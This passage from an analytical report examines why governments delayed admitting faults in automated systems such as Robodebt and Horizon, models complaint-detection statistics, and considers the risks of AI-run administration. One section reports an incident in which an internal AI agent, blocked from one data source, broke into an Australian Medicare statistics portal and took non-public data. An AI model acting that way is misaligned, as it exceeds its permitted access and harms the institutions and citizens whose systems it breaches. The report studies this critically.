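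Agencies also dealt with complaints one at a time. Human Services cancelled the debts of people who won at the tribunal but went on averaging everyone else's income. When Sandra Palmen recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents as a group, her managers chose to reassess them individually. Johnson and colleagues found that an algorithm was less likely to fall when its owner settled complaints in private, although they based this on their reading of 40 histories, not a statistical test. Nearly every administration handles complaints individually, including those that were quick to admit a problem. Canada's pay offices worked through individual requests, and Gavin Williamson first responded to the exam results by offering individual appeals. The practice prolongs a delay mainly when nobody else brings the complaints together. Two news organisations did so within weeks for child benefit, but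 the first coverage to bring the subpostmasters' cases together came nearly eight and a half years after Alan Bates's complaint.

Money helps to explain the delays over Robodebt, which had a large savings target, and MiDAS, whose penalties went into the agency's own account. By contrast, when a court ruled in 2020 against SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, the government soon announced that it would not appeal. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) suggests that the government lost little by giving SyRI up, because it had apparently never found much fraud. Child benefit is again the exception. HMRC also expected large savings, but it could apologise for the bad travel data and keep most of the programme, whereas Robodebt would have lost much of its income without averaging. Revenue probably delays an admission only when the admission would end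 the revenue. It explains the Horizon delay less well, since the Post Office spent over £100 million defending the group action, far more than it could have hoped to recover from those claimants' branches.

Suspicion of the victims fits the delays in the four long cases but not those elsewhere. In the long cases, officials had marked people as thieves, cheats or debtors, which gave everyone a reason to discount what they said. But HMRC suspected parents of hiding a move abroad and still backed down quickly. Nobody accused disabled people in Arkansas or Idaho of dishonesty, yet they waited for years. The frail Australians in the aged care queue are not under suspicion either. Suspicion may make complaints easier to ignore, but agencies can also ignore people they don't suspect.

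Withheld advice is the hardest of the seven to test. Post Office lawyers kept Simon Clarke's opinion from convicted subpostmasters, Australian departments left unwelcome legal advice in draft or did not pass it on, and Palmen's memo stayed hidden for three and a half years. In Michigan, Stephen Geskey testified that the agency had ignored his warning, but its date is unclear. Investigators with legal powers opened the files in the long cases but hardly ever in the short ones, so HMRC, for example, may hold an embarrassing memo about child benefit that has never been disclosed. Phoenix also suggests that secrecy alone is not enough to cause a long delay. Its executives concealed what they knew from their superior, but the department still recognised the problem within months because unpaid wages are hard to hide.

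Delays were generally longer where a court or watchdog had reassured the agency. In the two longest, Horizon and the all-or-nothing rule, senior judges had sided with the agency. In Robodebt, ministers could answer critics for more than two years by citing an Ombudsman's report that did not condemn averaging. MiDAS had no such support. Appeal judges, state auditors and the federal Labor Department all criticised it, and its delay was the shortest of the four. CAF 11 fits less well, because it took longer than MiDAS even though the department lost in its country's highest administrative court. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, but I find this one of the more convincing explanations because officials at the time cited the rulings and the report as reasons to carry on. The agencies had also helped to produce the reassurance, by controlling the evidence that reached the judge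 in Castleton's case and by misleading the Australian Ombudsman.

The remaining explanation, that an admission would have created a large bill, separates the fast and slow cases best. The Post Office faced having criminal convictions reopened, Australia had to refund $746 million, Michigan had tens of thousands of accusations to review, and Dutch officials wrote openly about the danger of a precedent. Ofqual owed nobody money for a grade it had replaced, and HMRC owed most families a few weeks' benefit. Canada had to pay its employees their wages whether or not it admitted anything, so denying the problem saved it nothing.

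But the liability is partly a result of the delay, since Robodebt's refunds and the Post Office's convictions both mounted up over the years. When Bates complained in December 2000, he was disputing a few thousand pounds, and the Post Office could have investigated at little cost. Growing liability can't explain why it didn't. It better explains why managers resisted an independent review in 2010, after ten years of convictions. The early neglect needs a more ordinary explanation, such as helpline staff treating every call as a separate problem. By the time someone more senior looked at the complaints together, the Post Office had much more to lose by admitting the problem.

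## How early complaint records could have shown the fault

To examine its complaints as a group, an agency needs a weekly count by cause and a rule for deciding when the count is too high. Neither costs much. How soon they would expose a fault depends mainly on how many wronged people complain and where clerks file their complaints.

### From wrong decisions to extra complaints

A new fault adds this many complaints a week under the heading where they belong:

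extra complaints = N × w × c × f

Here N is the number of decisions in a week, w is the share that are wrong, c is the chance that a wronged person complains, and f is the chance that a clerk files the complaint under the right cause.

The following example is an illustration with invented figures, though 20,000 decisions a week is close to the rate at which Robodebt's notices went out in late 2016. A new version of a benefits program gets 20 per cent of its 20,000 weekly decisions wrong. One wronged person in fifty complains. Clerks file half of these complaints under "debt miscalculated" and the rest under headings such as "missing documents". Then

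20,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 40.

If a program wrongs 4,000 people a week and 40 of them complain, a complaint heading that usually receives 100 complaints a week will receive 140. The other 3,960 people will not appear in the count.

A supervisor might notice the 140, or might put it down to a postal delay or a story on the radio. One high week is easy to explain away, so a better rule covers several weeks.

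### The cumulative sum test

Factories and public health offices use a rule of this kind, the cumulative sum test. The agency keeps a running total and updates it every week:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's complaints − k)

It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. The sum never falls below zero, because otherwise a quiet year would build up a large negative total and delay the alarm when a new fault appeared.

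The reference value k lies between the usual level and the level the agency wants to catch. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula, which for a rise from 100 to 140 yields

k = (140 − 100) / ln(140 / 100) = 118.9.

An ordinary week of 100 complaints is below the reference value, so the sum stays at or near zero. If complaints jump to 140 a week, the sum grows by 21.1 each week and passes the alarm threshold of 60 in the third week, when it reaches 63.3.

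A cumulative sum can detect a change that is missed when each observation is judged alone. In *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), a cumulative sum of escalator maintenance records raised an alarm by the sixteenth observation, even when set to give only one false alarm in about 3,000. A chart that judged each observation alone missed the change, despite a more sensitive setting that allowed one false alarm in 50.

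A threshold of 60 would almost never produce a false alarm if people complained independently, at an average of 100 a week. But real complaints come in clusters, after a mass mailing or a television report. According to *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009), false alarms can be much more or less frequent than planned when the data do not follow the assumed pattern.

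The agency also has to know how many complaints it usually receives. Heidema and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 200 past observations, which is nearly four years of weekly counts, and call it impractical. They study small counts, where a wrong estimate matters most, so an agency with 100 complaints a week could manage with fewer observations.

A program that is faulty from its first day has no fault-free period to compare with. But the Post Office installed Horizon over more than two years, so it could have compared reports of unexplained shortfalls from branches that had the system with reports from branches that did not have it yet.

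### A fault that grows slowly

Suppose instead that the program starts without errors and the share of wrong decisions grows by 0.1 percentage point a week, perhaps because it relies on records that nobody updates. Complaints then rise by

20,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.2 a week.

Weekly complaints take about 95 weeks to climb from 100 to the reference value, and until then a typical week adds nothing to the sum. If every week matched its average, the alarm would come in week 119. Chance variation would probably trigger it some weeks earlier.

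| Illustration | Alarm | Share wrong at the alarm | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fault | Week 3 | 20% | 12,000 |
| Gradual fault, fixed usual level | Week 119 | 11.9% | About 143,000 |
| Gradual fault, usual level re-estimated each quarter | Possibly never | – | No limit |

The slow fault wrongs almost twelve times as many people before the alarm, although its error rate never reaches that of the sudden one.

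Disease monitors often recalculate the usual level from recent data, as in the last row of the table. *FluBreaks*, a system for spotting flu epidemics, uses the previous seven weeks and leaves a one-week gap so that a new outbreak doesn't raise its own baseline. This suits flu, which spreads within weeks, but a one-week gap doesn't keep an error that grows over years out of the baseline.

If the agency resets its usual level each quarter to the average of the previous 13 weeks, the count is never more than about four complaints above that level. After nearly ten years, half of all decisions would be wrong and complaints would have doubled to 200 a week, but the sum would still keep falling back to zero.

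Agencies have decent reasons to update the level they compare complaints against, since caseloads grow and a new online form can make complaining easier. They could count complaints per thousand decisions to adjust for caseload growth, and run a second test against a level fixed before the program started.

Robodebt's surge of complaints in late 2016 was abrupt enough for either version to detect. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule would have been harder to detect. It had been in force for years, so the usual level of complaints probably already included complaints about it.

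### How many wronged people complain

Surveys suggest that far more than one wronged person in fifty complains. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman handles unresolved complaints about British government departments and the health service in England. In a survey it commissioned in April 2016, 36 per cent of people who were unhappy after using a public service had complained. The campaign group TaxPayers' Alliance's *If you have a problem with a public service* gives 49 per cent for an earlier year. If 36 per cent complained in the example, the fault would add 720 complaints a week and set off the alarm at once.

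These surveys cover only people who already know that something went wrong. In Michigan, many people never saw the notice that accused them of fraud, and others may trust a computer's figure and pay. Even people who know about an error may not complain. In a later survey by PHSO (2022), only 19 per cent thought a complaint would make a difference, and 31 per cent worried that the organisation might treat them differently afterwards. People who rely on the agency to pay their rent have more reason than most to worry about that.

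Robodebt suggests a much lower rate. The New Daily's *Government defends controversial Centrelink debt system as complaints continue* (2017) reported that in early January 2017 the social services minister, Christian Porter, called the scheme an "overwhelming success". The transcript of Porter in *Centrelink Debt* shows that he based this claim on only 276 people having complained out of 169,000 completed reviews, a rate of 0.16 per cent.

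But about 33,800 people, the 20 per cent whose reviews ended without a debt, had to explain themselves to the department although they owed nothing. Even if all 276 complaints came from this group, fewer than one in a hundred of them complained. Counting the people with false debts among the other 80 per cent would lower the rate further. The department may have recorded only some of the complaints, though. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017) reports 331 complaints to that office alone between November 2016 and March 2017, a period that only partly overlaps with Porter's.

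If 0.8 per cent of the people wronged complain, the sudden fault in the example adds only 16 complaints a week to the count. The total of 116 is below the reference value, so the alarm could take years to go off, even though the program wrongs 4,000 people every week. If clerks filed every complaint under the right heading, the fault would add 32, and the alarm would go off in the fifth week. An agency has little control over how many people complain, but it can train its clerks and read a sample of their files.

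Complaint rates also differ between groups. *Older patients use NHS more but complain less*, from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, reports an August 2022 survey on care during the pandemic. Among people over 55, 25 per cent would have been willing to complain, compared with 34 per cent of younger people. In the countryside 21 per cent would have been willing, compared with 33 per cent in towns. A program that mainly harms frail or isolated people can therefore draw reassuringly few complaints.

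Ombudsmen may learn of a fault late. According to Local Government Lawyer, 36 per cent of people who complained about English councils, care providers or schools in 2014 spent more than a year trying to resolve the problem before they went to the Local Government Ombudsman. If an ombudsman ran the cumulative sum test instead of the agency, some of the complaints in it could be about problems more than a year old.

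### Complaints that nobody adds up

The test is useless if an agency answers each complaint and then closes the file. A Dutch city may be doing this with Avola, a program that applies the welfare rules and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined the city's public register of algorithms with eight participants from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman and civil society groups. Complaints went back to the caseworker responsible for the case. In its own assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights, the city said that errors happened but were too marginal to quantify, and that nobody tracked them.

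De Troya and colleagues infer that the city may treat complaints one by one and never analyse them for a pattern. They present this as a possible failure, not one they observed. But if an agency does not count errors, it has no basis for calling them marginal.

Two American databases show that whether reports expose a fault depends on how an organisation uses them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks to the bank concerned, which must reply to the customer. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) knew of no enforcement or new law that had followed from patterns in these complaints, although academics had found troubling patterns in the same data. The health authorities, by contrast, search reports of bad reactions to vaccines for any reaction reported unusually often, and have discovered several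 side effects that way.

Vaccine reports can also reveal harm to a small group that would hardly change the national total. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a group accounts for a much larger share of the reports than of the people vaccinated. The researchers applied it to reports of heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, in the order they arrived. It would have singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April 2021, depending on the version of the test. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and they had to assume how readily different groups report, because the reports don't reveal it.

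The same comparison would suit a case like CAF 11. A few hundred families would barely change the national count of complaints about childcare benefit, but they all used the same childminding agency. A clerk who recorded the provider's name with each complaint could have seen that one small provider accounted for far more complaints than its size would explain.

### What an alarm costs

The test detects a new enforcement campaign but doesn't distinguish a tolerable program from a bad one, because people who were rightly charged also complain. Suppose that one in 200 of them does, and that half of these complaints are filed under the same heading as those from people wrongly charged. If only 5 per cent of the 20,000 decisions are wrong, the wrongly charged add 10 complaints a week and the rightly charged add 47 or 48. This brings the total to about 158, which sets off the alarm in the second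 week. If 20 per cent are wrong, the total is 180 and the alarm goes off in the first week.

False alarms also use up staff time. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes a project that monitored reports from veterinarians and set its test to give one false alarm a year. An agency that did the same for each of a hundred complaint headings would have about two false alarms to investigate every week, and its staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

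Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have applied cumulative sums to death records from English health service hospitals and written to hospitals where too many patients with a particular condition have died. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the system was critical in starting the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care. The system is more reliable than a complaint count because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

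Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 mortality alerts between 2007 and 2016. They examined 154 that the regulator had asked hospitals to investigate. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69 per cent of these cases, and in 25 per cent they thought failings might have affected patients. The hospitals were judging themselves, and the study did not include reviews at hospitals without an alert, so it is unclear how many of these problems a review would have found even without an alert.

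The system was also much slower than the three weeks in the example. A letter went out a median of 15 weeks after the sum passed the threshold, and investigations that included a review of patients' files took a median of a year. The regulator pursued 79 per cent of first alerts but only 44 per cent of alerts that repeated one from the previous twelve months, so a persistent problem could receive less attention than a new one.

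### Rechecking fifty decisions by hand

When complaints raise an alarm, an agency can cheaply find out whether its program is at fault or people merely dislike being charged. It can have someone recheck a random sample of recent decisions by hand, including those nobody disputed.

Suppose an error rate of 5 per cent is tolerable and 20 per cent is not. In a sample of n decisions with a true error rate p, the chance of finding exactly x wrong ones is

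P(x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

An agency could check 50 decisions and treat six or more errors as proof of a serious fault. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, the sample will contain two or three errors on average, and the chance of six or more is 3.8 per cent. If the true rate is 20 per cent, it will contain ten on average, and the chance of fewer than six is 4.8 per cent. Fifty is the smallest sample that keeps the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a fault both below 5 per cent. The hospitals in the English study reviewed a median of 24 files per alert. If the agency checked only 24 decisions and set the alarm at four errors, it would miss an error rate of 20 per cent about one time in four.

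One official who spent two hours on each file could check fifty files in 100 hours, or less than three weeks of work. In Michigan, staff eventually reversed 85 per cent of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone, so a sample of fifty of those findings would have contained about 42 wrong ones.

Regular samples also help with the gradual fault, because the agency compares the errors with a fixed standard rather than with last quarter's level. If it rechecked 200 decisions at the end of each quarter and raised an alarm at 16 errors, it would have an almost two-in-three chance of catching the fault by week 78. If the error rate stayed at 5 per cent, the risk of a false alarm would be just under 5 per cent each quarter.

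Whoever rechecks the sample has to compare the files with the law and the original evidence, because a Dutch official who rechecked files under the all-or-nothing rule would have found nothing wrong with them. Preferably, the reviewer should not work for the managers who run the program.

A faster test of complaints helps only if somebody also acts on the result. Human Services had checked income averaging against hand calculations in 2014 and launched Robodebt despite what the check showed, so a faster test would have made little difference in that case.

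## What such delays would mean for an administration run by AI

An AI administration is a government body in which AI systems take or prepare most of the decisions about citizens. Its decisions could drift, meaning that they gradually depart from what the law and elected officials intend. It could also reach entrenchment, the point at which returning to the earlier way of working costs more than a government can or will pay. Complaints protect people against drift only if the government admits the fault and repairs it before that point:

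time to first complaint + detection + acceptance + repair < time to entrenchment

Suppose the first complaint comes 6 months after the drift starts, detection takes another 12 months, acceptance takes 30 and repair takes 12. The 30 months are roughly the median for the four long cases, and the other figures are invented. The government would then finish repairs 60 months after the drift started, which is a year too late if entrenchment comes at 48 months.

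### A three-year delay at one agency

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a month and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. In three years, which is less than the median acknowledgement delay in the long cases, it makes

100,000 × 0.02 × 36 = 72,000

wrong decisions. If its supplier replaces the model every four months, the ninth replacement arrives as the three years end. The agency then admits a fault in a system nine versions old.

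The administration could truthfully add that it no longer uses the system people complained about, much as the Post Office did about older versions of Horizon. But a new model can have the same fault, for example because it works from the same written instructions or learned from the old model's decisions. It may also have a different fault that people have only just begun to complain about.

The agency would also have to find the 72,000 wrong decisions among 3.6 million. If an official needs two hours for each file, rechecking all 3.6 million would take 7.2 million hours, or a year's work for about 4,500 people. A newer model could do it much faster if the agency had kept the evidence behind each decision, but the victims would then have to trust one AI system to find another's mistakes.

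### What becomes hard to reverse

Phoenix, the Canadian government's pay system, comes closest to entrenchment among the cases so far. According to Canada's Auditor General, the government replaced about 1,200 pay advisers in 46 departments and agencies with some 550 staff at a single centre. When Phoenix failed, far fewer people could still work out pay by hand, and the government is still years from replacing the system.

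Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that switching off an AI system does not restore the human skills it displaced, and that the routines built around it tend to survive. The argument is mostly conceptual. One of its two examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped, and Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows how the tool affected Amazon's recruiters afterwards.

Old records can also disappear, as some did when Michigan moved its claims to MiDAS. Frimpong describes how a program's wrong classifications enter the agency's files, where later readers take them for facts. An agency that trained each new model on its past decisions would routinely treat such errors as facts.

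Meanwhile, other public bodies act on the system's output. Criminal courts convicted subpostmasters on Horizon's figures. In the Dutch benefits scandal, youth-protection services removed children from their homes more than 1,600 times, according to Amnesty International figures that Frimpong cites. Refunding the benefit does not undo these removals. Frimpong treats them as a secondary result of the families' financial trouble, though debt is hard to separate from other reasons in any one family.

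Liability also grows during the delay, as it did in the Dutch case. In Australia, the Targeted Compliance Framework uses some automation to suspend or cancel jobseekers' payments. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman found cancellations under the framework unlawful in 2025, and that the 2026 budget listed it as an "unquantifiable liability". The Ombudsman's report is subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". A program can evidently stop complying with the law because nobody updates it when the law changes.

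### How far the earlier cases apply

None of the four long cases involved an AI system that made the decisions itself. Even the Dutch risk model, which learned from data, only picked families for staff to check.

The reasons governments were slow to admit faults would probably apply to AI too, because they lay in the agencies rather than the programs. A minister who faces an enormous refund has the same motive to wait whether the fault is in a formula or a neural network. The evidence on how faults are detected is less applicable to AI. Robodebt's fault can be explained in one sentence, and government lawyers objected to it before the scheme began, but an AI system that weighs a whole file may have no fault that can be explained so briefly.

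*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also gives a more general argument that AI would make governments less responsive. It argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that the pressure on states to serve them would weaken as AI takes over that work, even if no machine seizes power.

The long cases support part of this argument. Colleen Taylor in Australia and Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands objected in writing to the agencies they worked for, and an AI administration would employ fewer people like them. But the agencies ignored both women, so human staff protected citizens less than the argument seems to require. Citizens would also keep their votes and their courts, and they could use AI themselves. A program that matched Alan Bates's complaint with those of other subpostmasters in 2001 might have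 shortened their wait by eight years. Outside pressure ended all four long waits, so the main harm from losing human staff might be that investigators would lack the memos that showed what an agency knew.

### Reasons to expect longer delays

An AI system could answer complaints about its own decisions and draft the reports that managers and ministers read. An AI helpline could give every caller a fluent, specific explanation that was as wrong as what the Post Office's helpline told subpostmasters, and it might be more convincing. If one model produces the decision, the reply and the summary for the minister, the same misreading of the law could appear in all three, and a reader who compared them would find no discrepancy. This is conjecture, since none of the cases here involved such a helpline.

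Drift may also be too gradual to show up in complaint counts, especially if the agency keeps updating the number it considers normal.

Courts might find it harder to help people when an AI system makes the decisions. Deanna Amato's case undermined every debt based on averaging alone, because all of them relied on the same step. Someone who challenges an AI system's overall assessment of their file may prove only that the result was unreasonable in their own case. The agency can then correct that result and call it an exception. To show a pattern, the person would need the agency's data on thousands of other people.

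People whom a program wrongly favours seldom complain. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the system that calculates Australia's age pension. Between July 2021 and June 2024, estimated underpayments came to $1.33 billion and overpayments to $3.67 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the error by value was in pensioners' favour, though some of it may have come from what pensioners reported rather than from the program. If an AI system gradually became too generous, complaints would give almost no warning, and people would be budgeting around the money by the time an auditor noticed.

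### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

Citizens cannot complain about a harm they cannot see. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

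The government later tabled almost 100 pages of messages in parliament, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
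| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The government heard nothing for the first 83 of the 97 days, although OpenAI had a record of the incident for at least 29 of those 83. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the wait and that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI has since admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

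Once informed, the agency acted fairly quickly, although it rated the incident as low-impact. It also worried about publicity. Its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent.

The agent was external, and nobody had asked it to decide anything about a citizen, so the breach was not a case of drift. But an agency's own AI agents would have legitimate access to far more than a statistics portal. If one misused a citizen's file, that person would probably never know, and the misuse would not appear in complaint records.

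### Reasons to expect shorter delays

The same incident shows the advantage of an AI system that keeps detailed logs. Nobody had complained about the breach; OpenAI found it by reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. No agency could review its human clerks' work that way, because most of what a clerk reads and considers is never recorded.

Logs help only those who can read them, though, and the subpostmasters could not read Horizon's.

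An agency can also rerun an AI system on old cases. Before installing a new version, it could run both versions on the same 10,000 past files. If they disagreed on 3 per cent, officials would have 300 files to read, the ones most likely to show what had changed. The comparison would miss any error that both versions share. The agency would also need to have kept the old model, which may be difficult if a supplier runs it on its own computers and retires it. Past decisions are also a poor standard if the officials who made them misread the law.

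An AI system could read all the complaints together, including those that clerks had filed under the wrong heading. This would make it much easier to count them by cause.

### Whether faster detection is enough

In the 60-month example, better logs might cut detection from 12 months to 1, but the total would still be 49 months, one month too long. Halving the time to acceptance instead, with detection still at 12 months, would reduce the total to 45 months, and the repair would come in time. In the more extreme case of Robodebt, instant detection would have saved about one month out of 35, counting from the public outcry.

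Early detection could help a government admit errors sooner, because there would be less to repay. If each of the 2,000 monthly errors costs $1,000 to correct, the agency owes $4 million after two months and $72 million after three years. An official can probably admit to owing the smaller sum without ending a minister's career.

The bill for putting things right was small at the start of Horizon and Robodebt, but that was not enough to bring an admission. A small bill makes it easier to admit a fault, but someone still has to want to admit it.

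### Evaluative judgements in Australia's disability insurance

On 19 August 2026 Australia's parliament changed the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The scheme pays for the support of people with permanent and significant disabilities. The agency that runs it may now use computer programs for decisions that involve discretion, an evaluative judgement or a "state of mind", such as being satisfied that someone meets a requirement.

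Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the agency's head must publish a standard operating procedure, in the form of a decision tree, before a program can decide cases. The tree lists circumstances any one of which always leads to a yes, and others any one of which always leads to a no. A human decides every other case. A program might, for instance, approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

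A procedure of this kind resembles Robodebt's fixed rules more than an AI system that weighs a whole file. One advantage is that a court can read a decision tree and declare one branch unlawful, but a wrong branch would affect everyone who reached it.

Brennan and colleagues, who wrote about the bill in May, knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed agencies to automate discretionary decisions. They objected that parliament could not veto the operating procedure and that the minister could later add more kinds of decision, in theory until the whole scheme was automatic. Only the agency's head could replace a program's wrong decision, and nothing obliged the head to consider every request to do so. They expected a backlog in which faults affecting many people would be easy to miss.

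The department's memorandum replies that the law treats a program's decision as the head's own, so the usual rights of review remain. This also deals with what Healthed calls "agency laundering", in which officials distance themselves from a decision by attributing it to an algorithm. Passing every correction through one office might even speed up detection, because in the long cases the evidence often reached only people who lacked the power to act. But this would work only if the head looked for patterns in the corrections, and the backlog that Brennan and colleagues predict would make that difficult.

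They worry more about a planned tool for assessing what support people need. As they understand the proposals, staff would interview the person but could not change the tool's result. The review tribunal could no longer change a plan directly, only order another assessment. Someone who won there might be assessed again with the same tool and get the same result.

The government added safeguards while the bill was in parliament. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and someone unconnected with the agency will review the changes in 2029. The later amendments, in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), seem to draw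 on Robodebt. They require the agency to tell people why it thinks they owe money, give them 28 days to respond, and let them offer other evidence if they have not kept a record in the required format.

These rules should prevent some individual injustices. They would be less effective against a fault in the program that the agency did not want to admit. The agency could again have a financial reason not to admit one, because the same law lets the minister cut funding for some kinds of support.

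Parliament could still restrict such automation. Kate Chaney's bill of September 2026 would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

### Which remedies would cut which delay

Independent sampling mainly shortens the time it takes to detect errors. It also finds people whom the program wrongly favours, which complaints don't. The earlier test of 50 decisions would miss the 2 per cent error rate in the example, because it treats 5 per cent as tolerable. Distinguishing 2 per cent from half a per cent would take a sample of about 500 decisions, and the agency would need a new sample for each version of the model. Someone outside the agency also has to receive the results. The disability agency plans to report the results of its tests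 and audits to its own senior bodies, but an internal test did not stop Robodebt.

Public registers of algorithms are a weaker tool for detecting harm. In the Dutch city that de Troya and colleagues studied, participants who mapped the welfare program together identified dangers that the register alone would not have shown them, including wrongful refusals and people's inability to contest a decision.

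A law could require an agency to suspend a program once reviewers reverse more than a set share of its decisions, so that nobody would have to admit a fault first. Almost any threshold would have suspended MiDAS, because so few of its fraud findings survived an appeal. But people with strong cases appeal more often, so a threshold based on appeals could also stop a sound program. Agencies could also keep the reversal rate low by settling cases before a ruling, as the Australian government tried to do with Madeleine Masterton. Reviewing a random sample of decisions would avoid both problems. The law would also have to specify what happens during a suspension, because stopping payments along with the program would hurt the people the law was meant to protect.

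A duty either to appeal against an adverse ruling or to apply it to everyone in the same position would also shorten the time a government takes to accept that its system is wrong. Such a duty might have settled the question of averaging within a year or so of Terry Carney's first ruling against it. It would have done little for the Dutch parents, because their highest court upheld the all-or-nothing rule. With an AI system, the government would also have to search the logs for similar cases, since the ruling might not contain a general rule to apply.

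A rule in the disability law could support such a duty. If the agency does not decide on a request for reassessment within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, and the person can seek a review. Parliament could apply the same rule to an ombudsman's unanswered warning about a program and let a court examine the refusal.

The disability law's temporary rules lapse after 12 months. If the authority to use a program also lapsed, its defenders would have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its critics having to find a way to stop it. However, a yearly vote on Robodebt in mid-2017 would have come just after the Ombudsman's mild report, and the government would probably have used the report to win. An expiry date therefore works best when a sample is due shortly before it. The authority should also cover only one version of a model, so that an agency cannot replace the model without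 new approval.

Keeping a human process in working order shortens the repair and delays entrenchment. It also makes suspending the system a credible option, as teachers' grades did for England's exam algorithm. In the example, staff could decide 1 per cent of the cases themselves, or 1,000 a month. At two hours each, that is work for about 15 people. If they decided without seeing the AI system's answers, the agency would have a monthly sample to compare with the system's results. Fifteen people could not take over the whole workload, which would need about 1,500, but they could train others and handle the most urgent cases. The agency would have to keep paying them through years when they seemed only to duplicate work the system did more cheaply.
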